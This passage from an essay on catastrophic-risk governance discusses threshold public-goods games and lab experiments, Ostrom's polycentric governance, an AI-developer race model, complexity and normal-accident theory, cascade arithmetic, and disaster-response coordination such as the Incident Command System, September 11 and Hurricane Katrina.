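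When safety depends on every organisation holding, shared causes of failure raise the chance that all of them hold, provided average reliability stays the same. Suppose fifty organisations are each 99 per cent reliable on average, but budget cuts in one year out of ten lower every organisation's reliability to 95 per cent, while in other years it is a little over 99.4 per cent. The chance that all fifty hold in a randomly chosen year is then 69 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if failures were independent, because failures are concentrated in fewer years. In a bad year, though, the chance that at least one fails is 92 per cent, and several may fail at once, which is when a rescue team would be most stretched. If one failure can also cause another, the organisations' reliabilities are no longer fixed and cannot simply be multiplied together.

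### A threshold game

Sometimes protection works only if total contributions reach a threshold. Suppose ten countries can each pay 1 towards preventing a catastrophe that would cost each of them 5, and the effort succeeds only if at least eight pay.

It is an equilibrium for eight of the ten countries to pay, because no country gains by changing its choice alone. If one of the eight withdraws, it saves 1 and loses 5, and the two that do not pay have no reason to start. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, because a single country that paid would lose 1 and suffer the catastrophe anyway. The countries much prefer the first equilibrium, so they only have to agree on who pays. That may still be awkward, since there are 45 ways to pick the eight and every country would rather be one of the other two. Once they agree, nobody needs to police the agreement. Barrett describes nature as enforcing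 it, since any country that defects would suffer the catastrophe.

Now suppose that nobody knows the threshold, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Each payment raises the chance of success by one-tenth, whatever the others do. This is worth 0.5 (a tenth of 5) to the country that pays, which is less than the 1 it costs, but it is worth 5 to the ten countries together. So nobody pays, the catastrophe is certain, and each country loses 5 when it could have been safe for 1. The danger is as large as before and the countries care about it just as much, but they no longer have reason to pay because none can be sure that its payment will be decisive.

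Cooperation survives a little uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be 7, 8, 9 or 10, a country that withdraws when everybody is paying raises the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points, so it expects to lose 1.25 to save 1. All ten will therefore keep paying. Cooperation collapses if there are more than five equally likely thresholds.

### What people did in the laboratory

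In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a richer version of this game for money, in groups of ten. The students did not know that the game was about climate change. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everybody lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold. Before buying, each student proposed a non-binding target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to buy a number of chips.

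When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Ten of the 20 groups faced a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided it, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups less successful. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen were certain to suffer it, and the other four reduced its probability only to between 80 and 93 per cent. Average group purchases fell from just over 150 chips to fewer than 80.

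Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, about 167 chips against 150, but roughly four in five then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. With a known threshold, 98 per cent bought at least what they had pledged. Both failures with a known threshold came from one person who fell far short.

An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that came back. If the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip cut the buyer's expected loss by €15/*R*. Buying therefore made sense only if the uncertainty was small, with *R* below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this limit with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves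 completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups failed.

A later experiment suggests that the effect of threshold uncertainty depends on how contributions are combined. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran a similar game with 580 students in Vienna. They compared groups whose contributions were added together with groups in which every member had to reach the threshold, known as a weakest-link rule. Where contributions were added together, uncertainty had no significant effect. Groups that knew the threshold reached it 60 per cent of the time, and those given a wide range of possible thresholds had an average chance of 50 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty cut the success rate from 90 to 15 per cent.

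Average contributions under the weakest-link rule hardly changed, but 17 per cent of students now gave fewer than 15 tokens, where almost none had before. If 17 people in 100 fall short, the probability that a random group of ten contains none of them is 0.83¹⁰, or 16 per cent, by the same calculation as for the fifty careful bodies.

Carlsson and colleagues cannot fully explain why their results for total effort differ from the earlier ones. Their students mostly kept their pledges, perhaps because they had no practice rounds in which to see strangers let one another down. Their expensive tokens also cost only €0.50, which by the formula moves the dividing line from 15.8 to about 33. The theory therefore predicts success with the range of 140 to 160, but not the groups' fair success with a range 100 wide. Talking helped under every condition. Pledges raised success from 30 to 90 per cent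 with a known threshold and the weakest-link rule, but only from 2 to 15 per cent with an uncertain threshold.

Groups may fail to cooperate even when they know how much is needed to avoid catastrophe, if the amount is large. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online to play a ten-round game in groups of five. When safety required a group to give up half its money, every group that knew the threshold reached it. When it required three-quarters, 64 per cent did. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought, and were told almost exactly where it was. They contributed more from then on, but with only half the rounds left, 36 per cent reached the new threshold, not significantly better than the 28 per cent among groups that had faced the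 high, uncertain threshold from the start.

All of these experiments concern preventing the trigger, and all used small sums and players with equal means. Real governments can trade favours, and some are rich enough to pay for others. But the players had advantages that governments rarely have. They knew the exact odds, knew that the loss would affect everyone equally, and did not have to justify their spending to voters. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of a tipping point will usually not be enough to secure cooperation and that treaties should change the incentives directly, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

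### Ostrom's case for many centres

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career showing that people often solve such problems without a government commanding them or private owners dividing up the resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for a long time, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a family could send to the shared summer pasture only as many cows as it could feed through the winter, which anyone could check by looking in the barn.

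Ostrom's argument bears on catastrophe through polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-makers take account of one another. In her later work on climate change, she argued that cities, firms, regions and states need not wait for one global treaty. Many of them gain something locally from acting, such as cleaner air, and smaller units can try different rules and copy what works. People also cooperate more readily with those whose conduct they can see. She accepted that some would free ride and that emissions might move elsewhere.

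Cooperation of this kind works best in small groups with clear boundaries, a means of monitoring, and penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences. Ostrom also found that lasting arrangements let users help write the rules, gave them an easy way to settle disputes, and left them free to organise without interference from above. Larger systems nested small groups inside bigger ones. The two hundred laboratories could do the same by forming twenty-five groups of eight, in which members know one another well, with each group sending one person to a common board.

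People do not reliably create enforcement for themselves. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, a laboratory study of groups managing a shared resource, 96 per cent of groups made a conservation agreement, but only about a third set up any way to enforce it. Over half decided against penalties. The groups with enforcement cooperated better, and in the last round of discussion those that punished jointly did best.

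The main objection to extending Ostrom's findings is that the successes she studied mostly involved local, repeated interactions. *Societal causes of, and responses to, ocean acidification* argues that when actors are very numerous, widely scattered and mostly unknown to one another, cooperation usually needs a third party to coordinate it or a government to compel it. Barrett adds that numbers matter because a threat to punish a free rider works only if it is severe and believable, and the usual punishment is to stop supplying the public good. Two countries that share a lake can credibly threaten to answer pollution with pollution, but if some of the 190 countries that share the atmosphere stopped cutting emissions to punish one defector, they would mostly hurt themselves. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, after the United States declined to join.

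The lack of repetition is the harder gap to close for catastrophes. Villagers who put too many cows on a pasture see the grass thin and can change the rules next spring. Small initial fines work because a first offence does little damage, but with an engineered pathogen the first offence might be the catastrophe. Some prevention work does repeat, since laboratories file reports, inspect filters and train staff every month, and a group can reward or punish those habits long before anything escapes. Ostrom's conditions are more promising for that routine work than for the emergency itself.

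### Do AI developers all lose from a race?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, makes the strongest claim that voluntary coordination must fail for advanced AI. It sets out five conditions for what it terms a structural tragedy. First, several independent decision-makers face a problem that none can solve alone. Second, each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage that harms the others. Third, seeking an advantage is the better choice for each, whatever the others do. Fourth, everybody would be better off if all showed restraint than if nobody did. Fifth, something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a world authority or the difficulty of checking compliance.

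Let *C* be restraint, *D* seeking an advantage, and *Uᵢ* what party *i* gets. The third condition is that *Uᵢ*(*D*, others) > *Uᵢ*(*C*, others) whatever the others choose, and the fourth is that *Uᵢ*(all *C*) > *Uᵢ*(all *D*) for every party. By the third condition, any party showing restraint would gain by stopping, so the only equilibrium is the one in which every party seeks an advantage. By the fourth, every party would be better off if all showed restraint, but by the fifth, no one can enforce this. If any condition fails, escape from the trap becomes possible. Dasdan finds all five conditions in ten cases, including overgrazing, climate change and AI, and judges AI harder to control than nuclear weapons because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, compliance is difficult to verify, and entry is cheap.

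The logic is sound, but a given case may not meet the conditions. Although Dasdan counts bank runs as meeting all five, a depositor gains by withdrawing only if others might withdraw, so the third condition fails. A run is a coordination game in which everyone leaving their money in is also an equilibrium, which is why deposit insurance can prevent runs largely without paying out.

The fourth condition is the most questionable for AI, because it requires a race to harm the developers themselves by more than they gain. Suppose there are five developers, each of which gains 4 by racing. If all five race, each developer suffers harm *h*, and each racer causes a fifth of that harm. Each then ends up with 4 − *h*, so they all prefer mutual restraint only if *h* is more than 4. A developer that stops racing on its own gives up 4 and avoids *h*/5 of harm, so racing is the better choice, whatever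 the others do, only if *h* is less than 20. Dasdan's trap therefore exists when *h* is between 4 and 20.

If *h* is above 20, a developer that understands its position will hold back alone. Some AI companies have delayed work unilaterally, although they may have had other reasons. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause the whole harm, as under the weakest-link rule, a developer has no reason to hold back once another is racing, but it would be foolish to race first. Restraint by all five is therefore an equilibrium, and the developers need confidence that the others will hold back, which inspections might provide without any threat of punishment.

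If *h* is below 4, the developers have no reason to coordinate, however large the harm to everyone else. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, separates the losses that AI causes to third parties from those that fall on its developers and owners, and shows how often the two fall in different countries. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American firm, and the chatbot gives patients false advice. The patients bear the harm, the local company may be liable, and the law has not settled what the American firm owes. A catastrophe that killed everyone would make *h* enormous, but if it ruined a few poor countries, or came twenty years after the profits, the developers might prefer to race even if each could trust the others completely.

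## Why risks that spread through connected systems are hard to control

Organisations that trust one another and have every reason to cooperate can still fail if none of them knows what to guard against. Complexity theorists, who study systems whose many parts keep affecting one another, regard this as the usual situation with systemic risk. They argue that some systems produce failures nobody can foresee, and that such failures spread through connected systems. They conclude that governments and international bodies will fail against these dangers, because these institutions mostly work by identifying a problem, predicting its course and giving an expert agency rules for handling it.

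*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk at an effective altruism conference, takes the first premise furthest. It describes a world so interconnected that we can never come close to understanding it, though the speaker admits being unable to prove this fully. The argument needs only some dangerous failures that surprise the people in charge, and these certainly occur. It is more doubtful that surprise leads to loss of control, since a town can have a fire brigade without being able to predict fires.

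### Complicated and complex problems

In a 2020 article that develops their earlier paper, Pegram and Kreienkamp distinguish complicated problems from complex ones. A jet engine is complicated because it has many parts, but they relate in fixed ways, so an expert can take the engine apart, understand each piece and predict how the whole will behave. A problem is complex when its parts keep reacting to one another and to their surroundings. The same action may have a large effect one month and none the next, because the first attempt changed the conditions for the second.

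Developing, making and shipping a vaccine is mostly a complicated problem, suited to a plan with deadlines and a division of labour, but persuading people to take the vaccine is a complex one. Fisher and Sandberg describe a feedback loop of this kind from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some authorities were overconfident early on, which later made people doubt them and resist wearing masks. Infections rose, governments made masks compulsory, and people demonstrated against the rules. Those who govern a complex system are part of it, so they cannot adjust it from outside as a mechanic adjusts an engine.

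Most real problems are partly complicated and partly complex. Pegram and Kreienkamp borrow the term "restricted complexity" for systems that have several causes and no central authority but still show recurring patterns. They also accept that complexity depends partly on how well people understand a system at the time, which makes the distinction hard to apply in advance. A problem may look merely complicated until it goes wrong, and calling it complex only afterwards does not explain the failure.

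### Normal accidents and high reliability

A system can fail in ways its engineers did not foresee, even when they designed every part of it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case for this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which starts from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A minor fault stopped the pumps that fed water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened and then stuck, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut. The operators, believing that the reactor had too much water, cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had planned for all of them happening together.

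Perrow attributes accidents that spread through connected systems to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody designed and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university has many unplanned interactions, but a problem in one department can wait a few days. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow calls accidents there "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

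Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow also argues that tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, while interactive complexity calls for people on the spot to use their judgement, and that one organisation can hardly do both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve the rest.

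Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that had few serious accidents despite running dangerous operations. They observed air traffic controllers, the crews of American aircraft carriers and the staff of an electricity company with a nuclear plant. These organisations trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment, and encouraged staff to report mistakes. They also seemed to have found a way round Perrow's dilemma. A carrier runs by strict rank in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop the landings if they see a danger.

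Neither side has decisive evidence. Perrow worked from accidents, which show that unforeseen interactions happen but not how often good management prevents them. His theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts only that an accident will happen eventually, so ten safe years don't contradict it. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether worse organisations had the same habits or whether their cases had been lucky.

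Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near misses, even though this seemed a favourable case for the reliability school, since nobody doubted the importance of safety and the military had money and discipline. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, the one that signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights. Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. A defender of the reliability school can answer that people did stop the planes, and that no nuclear weapon has ever gone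 off by accident.

This debate is mostly about preventing the trigger, and it focused on organisations that could command their own staff. The US Navy can order a crew to repeat an exercise until it goes well and can buy a spare of everything. A network of two hundred laboratories would have to persuade two hundred directors to do the same. Even if the Berkeley researchers are right about carriers, their findings offer limited reassurance to anyone who has to rely on voluntary coordination.

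### A cascade in numbers

What happens after the first failure depends on how easily it spreads. Suppose that each failed body has links to *k* others and that each of those fails as a result with probability *q*. One failure then causes *R* = *kq* further failures on average. Each of these causes *R* more, so if *R* is below 1, the expected total, counting the first, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

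With four links per body, the results are:

| Chance of passing a failure along each link (*q*) | *R* | Chance that the first failure goes no further | Expected total of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 66% | 1.7 |
| 0.16 | 0.64 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 41% | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 33% | 25 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 24% | No limit except the size of the network |

Cutting *q* by one-sixth, from 0.24 to 0.20, reduces the expected number of failures from 25 to 5, but the same proportional cut from 0.12 to 0.10 reduces it only from 1.9 to 1.7. The strongest argument for modest coordination is therefore that making each body slightly less likely to drag down its neighbours, perhaps by warning them an hour earlier, can prevent many failures in a network close to the threshold, though it prevents very few in one that is already safe. Fisher and Sandberg refer to the same threshold when they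 give bringing an epidemic's reproduction number below 1 as an example of steering a system away from a tipping point.

It is hard to know how close a network is to the threshold. In ten separate incidents, the first failure would spread no further about four times if *q* were 0.20 and about three times if it were 0.24, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. The average of 25 failures when *q* is 0.24 is also misleading, because most cascades are much smaller and a few are very large. The standard deviation is about 107 failures, compared with 9 when *q* is 0.20.

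Above the threshold, with *q* at 0.30, about 60 per cent of cascades die out by chance, while the other 40 per cent continue until few bodies are left to fail. Such a network has about a one in five chance of getting through three incidents in a row without a large cascade, after which the people running it might reasonably believe that it is robust.

The model assumes that all bodies are alike and have the same number of links, that failure spreads along each link independently, and that the network is much larger than the cascade, with no two failing bodies threatening the same neighbour. But a hospital might cope when one neighbour closes and collapse when three do, so *q* would rise as the failure spread. Failures can also travel without direct links, as in the 2008 financial crisis, when falling prices hurt banks that had no dealings with the ones in trouble. People also notice a cascade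 and react, however, which lowers *q* if they have time. Because of these simplifications, the model's exact figures matter less than the steepness of the curve near *R* = 1.

### What complexity theorists recommend

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) explains why shocks may be spreading more easily through the world's systems. It adds two ideas, amplification and latent risk, to the familiar pair of hazard and vulnerability. Amplification makes a shock do far more damage than its direct impact, as when one ship stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021 held up billions of dollars of trade. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For instance, if countries cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a later war or collapse that stopped the spraying would also bring sudden warming.

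Arnscheidt and colleagues see vulnerability growing because the world is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. Their clearest example is food, which increasingly comes from a few staple grains, companies and exporting countries. This concentration raises output in normal years but leaves fewer alternatives if a grain or supplier fails. They illustrate the effect of connections with two other researchers' thought experiment, in which a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. More connection also prevents many small disasters, for example by letting a region with a bad harvest import grain. Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a way of sorting causes and do not measure whether total risk has risen.

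Pegram and Kreienkamp propose designing institutions for complex problems by starting with a "good enough" arrangement and continuing to change it. The usual method is to define a problem, break it into parts, work out the best solution and carry it out. Under their proposal, officials would gather data openly, including on slow changes such as the weakening of a health service, and would consult the people affected. They would set broad limits, let many bodies try different approaches within them, and make adjustments based on the results. Pegram and Kreienkamp want these methods to supplement the older ones, which still suit complicated tasks and emergencies that demand quick, decisive action.

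Most of this is sensible, but it has had little testing. The article's one case study, of the response to COVID-19, appeared in October 2020, less than a year into the pandemic. It shows where planned responses ran into trouble but does not compare bodies that followed the principles with those that did not. Experiments must also be able to fail safely, as Pegram and Kreienkamp stress, which rules them out where they would be most informative. For example, scientists may learn something about pandemics by making a pathogen more transmissible, but the experiment could start a pandemic.

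Fisher and Sandberg go further and list five conditions that they consider necessary for governing catastrophic risks:

- Those in charge recognise that certainty and full control are usually out of reach.
- They can decide flexibly and fast.
- They monitor the system continuously and act on what they find.
- People, groups and countries cooperate and coordinate.
- They invest in resilience and preparation before the event.

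They then score fourteen proposals from other researchers. Three meet all five conditions, including a method for making "dynamic adaptive" plans, in which planners decide beforehand which measurement will trigger which action. That would suit independent organisations well, because they could debate the actions in advance. Dispersed authority and the orchestration of interactions between institutions, the two proposals that most resemble pure coordination, meet only one condition each.

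The scores are Fisher and Sandberg's own judgements, which they explain at length only for the five best proposals. Calling the five conditions "necessary" is also too strong. Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing system of governance that meets all five, but countries eradicated smallpox, so either that campaign met them all or a system can succeed without meeting them all. Still, the list shows that coordination achieves little alone, because bodies that cooperate perfectly will fail if they have no stockpile and learn of the danger too late.

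Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply similar reasoning to AI, whose abilities can appear suddenly and whose faults can spread when many products rely on one model. They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, that rules change as conditions do, and that regulators accept a lower standard of evidence for dangers that spread. Regulators might, for example, tighten safety standards based on the interim results of a test in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They would act this early because the harm from delay usually multiplies, while the burdens of early action only add up.

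When damage spreads quickly, a regulator can be justified in acting on weak evidence. Suppose a regulator suspects a fault in a widely used share-trading program. Suspending the program causes a loss of 1. If the fault is real, waiting for complete evidence allows damage of 16, and the regulator must then suspend the program anyway. Waiting therefore leads to a loss of 17 if the fault is real and nothing if it isn't, so acting at once gives a lower average loss if the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. If the damage doubles twice more during the wait, it reaches 64 and the threshold falls to 1 in 65. But if the damage does not spread and stays at 2, the regulator should wait unless the chance is above 1 in 3.

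A regulator who follows this rule will act on many false alarms. At the 6 per cent threshold, sixteen of every seventeen suspensions would prove unnecessary. A body with legal power can impose these suspensions, though its reputation would suffer somewhat. A voluntary network would probably lose its members after the third or fourth. Flexible rules have a drawback too, since they can be easy to revoke. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among adaptable frameworks, but a president could revise it at will, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

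### Control without prediction

Some of the oldest safety measures don't require anyone to predict each failure. Foresters clear strips of land through a wood without knowing where lightning will strike, because a strip can stop a fire whatever started it. They need to know only how fires spread. The main weakness in the complexity theorists' argument is that it applies only to governance that has to name each failure beforehand, which will miss the surprising ones.

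In the cascade model, dividing a system into isolated groups limits the total number of failures. Suppose the two hundred laboratories share software, staff and supplies only within groups of eight. Even if *R* within a group were 1.2, one failure could bring down at most eight laboratories. Watertight compartments in a ship limit flooding in the same way.

A buffer is a reserve that absorbs a shock. It lowers *q*, the chance that one body's failure causes a body that depends on it to fail. A hospital with a week's supply of oxygen can keep running through a supplier's three-day breakdown, so the failure stops there. Redundancy also lowers *q*, by providing a second way to do the job. If *q* is 0.24 and every body acquires a backup that works three times in four, *q* falls to 0.06 and the expected number of failures falls from 25 to 1.3. That calculation assumes that the main supply and the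 backup do not share a cause of failure, such as the 2011 tsunami that disrupted carmakers' paint suppliers.

Pegram and Kreienkamp write that nonlinear processes can be governed, and they point to Hong Kong and New Zealand, which suppressed the coronavirus in 2020 with measures that they could tighten or relax. Neither government needed an exact forecast, though both places later had new outbreaks and closing borders was costly. Simple rules can also work well. Fisher and Sandberg mention Balinese rice farmers who came through centuries of war and political upheaval by copying their most successful neighbours, without needing to understand why those neighbours' harvests were good.

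Some measures to limit damage could help in more than one kind of disaster. ALLFED, an alliance that works on feeding people after disasters, has considered how stockpiles, greenhouses adapted to weak sunlight and protein from microbes could help if a huge volcanic eruption filled the sky with dust. Much of this would be as useful if the dust came from an asteroid impact, so preparing would not require predicting which disaster would come first.

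These measures still require some knowledge. Anyone building a reserve has to decide whether it should last a week or a year, and a firebreak ten metres wide won't stop a fire that throws sparks for a kilometre. The measures also do little to prevent the event that starts a catastrophe. An engineered pathogen that spreads before anyone shows symptoms may have passed every barrier before anyone thinks of closing it. The measures are therefore most useful for stopping the spread and limiting the damage, and only if somebody puts them in place beforehand. Fisher and Sandberg suspect that the hardest problem is persuading those in power to pay for them.

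Redundancy can also create risks. In 1968, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule early-warning base in Greenland. Its crew was assigned to watch the base so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a breakdown in communications. Sagan points out that if the plane had hit the base, the crash might have destroyed both the radar and the bomber serving as its backup, which would have looked much like an attack.

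### When coordination spreads failure

A coordinator usually brings organisations closer together, which can make failures spread further in the cascade model. In a network with *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.20, one failure leads to an expected total of 5. If a coordinator persuades every body to add one link, perhaps by sharing a supplier or a computer system, and trains their staff so that *q* falls to 0.19, each link is safer, but *R* rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the expected total from 5 to 20. With five links, *q* would have to fall to 0.16 to keep the expected total at 5.

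Suppose that all two hundred laboratories run their alarms through the office that collects their accident reports. If the office fails, and each laboratory then has only a 1 per cent chance of failing as a result, two laboratories will fail on average. That is more than twice as many as when a laboratory with four links fails at *q* = 0.20. Collecting the reports in one office made it possible to spot the same broken valve in nine places, but running every alarm through that office also makes it the most dangerous member of the network.

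Pegram and Kreienkamp argue more broadly that faster efforts to coordinate the global system have helped to make its means of coping more prone to failure, as institutions add layers of procedure. They support this mainly with other theorists' work, and there are counterexamples. When food prices jump, governments tend to restrict exports to protect their own people. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that this usually pushes prices up further. An agreement to keep exporting would slow the spread of price increases without creating new dependence, because the countries already trade with one another.

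The risk created by a new link between organisations depends mostly on what passes along it. A laboratory that learns of a neighbour's faulty valve can check its own, and it is no worse off if the neighbour closes the next day. But if it borrows the neighbour's technicians every weekend, the closure leaves it short of staff. Information can also do harm, since a rumour of a shortage may empty the shops, but correcting a false warning is usually easier than replacing a shared supplier. Organisations can therefore gain a good deal by sharing more information while reducing their dependence on one another.

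## How well coordination works in disaster response

In a disaster, organisations that have never shared anything suddenly need one another's ambulances, maps and staff. Researchers have studied coordination under threat more closely in disaster response than in any other field, partly because floods, fires and storms happen often and are well documented. Agencies report on their own performance, and parliaments hold inquiries after the worst cases. Sociologists began this work in the 1960s. *Collaborative Crisis Management*, by Bynander, Nohrstedt and colleagues, recounts one of the sociologists' early findings, that the arrangements for routine emergencies do not work particularly well in major disasters.

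A disaster response can involve more than a thousand organisations. *Managing Crises Collaboratively* (Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues, 2018) cites counts by Naim Kapucu and his associates of 1,607 organisations in the response to the September 11 attacks of 2001 and 580 in the response and recovery after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. Among 1,607 organisations there are about 1.3 million possible pairs. Many of those who came to New York were not part of any plan. SSRC's *Strength of a City* describes emergency services arriving from around the country, firms offering whatever help they could, and many volunteer groups forming on the spot to help with the search.

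Most of this research concerns limiting the damage, because responders usually arrive after the event has begun. Wildfires are the main exception, since firefighters also try to stop the spread.

### The Incident Command System

California's fire agencies designed the Incident Command System, a temporary chain of command for responders from different organisations, after wildfires in 1970 killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. According to *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007), the fires crossed the boundaries between fire services, which had no common vocabulary, management methods or communication systems and often worked at cross purposes. The word "tanker", for example, can mean a lorry to one crew and an aircraft to another.

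Suppose a chemical warehouse catches fire. The first senior officer to arrive takes command and at first does everything, from choosing the tactics to ordering more hoses. As other crews arrive, the commander hands these jobs to as many as four sections. Operations fights the fire, planning predicts what is likely to happen next, logistics finds equipment and food, and finance and administration tracks the costs. Each person reports to one supervisor, and everyone uses the same terms.

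If smoke from a fire drifts into the next county and the police suspect arson, several organisations have legal duties at the scene, and none might accept another's commander. Their leaders can then form a unified command, agreeing on one set of objectives and issuing one plan, typically for the next 24 hours. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* describes this as a way for bodies with their own authority or equipment to agree on goals and decide what each will contribute. A unified command can have strict lines of authority, as in the armed forces, but it can also work among bodies that cannot give one another orders.

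The system also limits how many people report to one supervisor, known as the span of control. The usual guidance is three to seven, with five as the ideal. When a supervisor has more, the commander adds a layer. With five subordinates each, two layers below the commander hold 30 people and five layers hold 3,905, so all 1,607 organisations in New York could in principle have fitted into five layers, with one reporting line each. But each layer adds delay. If each hand-off takes ten minutes, a question from the bottom layer takes 50 minutes to reach the commander, and the answer takes another 50 to return. A large command therefore works only if people near the bottom can decide most things for themselves. When the disaster covers a wide area, several commands operate side by side and report to a single area command.

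Moynihan calls the result a "hierarchical network". Its organisation chart looks like that of a single body, but the crews work for different employers that keep some of their independence. The commander resembles the lead organisation in Provan and Kenis's scheme, except that the arrangement ends with the emergency. Moynihan found that coordination still depended on trust and on the habit of returning favours.

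The Incident Command System has its best record in fighting wildfires, the purpose for which it was invented. Moynihan reports that the coordination problems seen in California's 1970 fires were mostly absent from two large fires there in 1993 and 2003. The state's most experienced incident commanders value the system's ready-made hierarchy and uniform vocabulary, but they consider it weaker at bringing in officials who are not firefighters and private groups that do not know the system. Firefighters meet often, train alike and do similar work, which makes them easier to coordinate than strangers.

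In 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the Incident Command System for every kind of emergency. From 2005, organisations had to use the national framework that contains it, the National Incident Management System (NIMS), to receive federal preparedness money (Natural Hazards Center, *NIMS in Action*, 2008). American agencies used the system to respond to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Moynihan points out that the department had no strong evidence that the system suited every crisis. Responders need time to set up a command, so the system can do little about harm that happens in the first few minutes.

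### New York and the Pentagon on September 11

The September 11 attacks allow a rough comparison, because responders at the Pentagon used the Incident Command System, while those in New York did not have a unified command. The fire department of Arlington County, Virginia, led the Pentagon response. The county's after-action report attributed the response's success partly to the system and partly to agreements with neighbouring services and years of joint training.

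During the September 11 attacks in New York, the police and fire departments ran separate command posts. Wolbers, Boersma and Groenewegen (2018), in *Introducing a Fragmentation Perspective on Coordination in Crisis Management*, write that the two departments also judged the danger of collapse differently. Police helicopter crews could see the upper floors of the north tower weakening, but their warnings did not reach the fire chiefs. The attacks killed 343 members of the fire department.

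Comparing the Pentagon and World Trade Center responses on September 11 does not prove that unified command would have saved the firefighters who died in the towers. The Pentagon is a low building, and only part of it collapsed, whereas the towers held thousands of people and stood for less than two hours after they were hit. Some firefighters heard an order to leave and stayed to help others. But the helicopter crews could have given the fire chiefs information they needed in one radio message.

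New York did better in the longer response. The city's emergency operations centre was in the World Trade Center complex, and its staff had to evacuate on the day of the attacks. They set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier within days. Emergency work continued in the meantime because many of the organisations already knew one another.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, broke the levees that protected New Orleans and flooded about four-fifths of the city. It killed well over a thousand people. In *Katrina as Prelude*, their testimony to a Senate committee, Leonard and Howitt (2006) called it the country's largest and most severe natural disaster in at least a century. Responsibility for preventing the flood had been split between federal engineers, who built the main levees, and local boards, which maintained them.

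No single body had everything New Orleans needed after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. The mayor could order an evacuation, and the city had police, firefighters and buses, but many of the buses flooded. The governor of Louisiana commanded the state's National Guard. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had money and stocks of food and water, but it was a small agency that mostly arranged for other bodies to act. The armed forces had helicopters, ships and troops, charities ran shelters, and private companies had full warehouses and lorries.

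The normal procedure linked these resources through requests. Local officials asked the state, the state sent FEMA a detailed request, and FEMA passed the task to another federal department, which found a supplier. In an ordinary storm, each step keeps Washington from sending things nobody needs. But a request gets through 81 per cent of the time if each of the four steps works 95 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent of the time if each works half the time. Katrina cut telephone lines and left local officials unable to travel around their own city, so they could hardly describe what they needed. Bynander and colleagues recount that the national plan did not allow for authorities that were unable to carry out their part of it.

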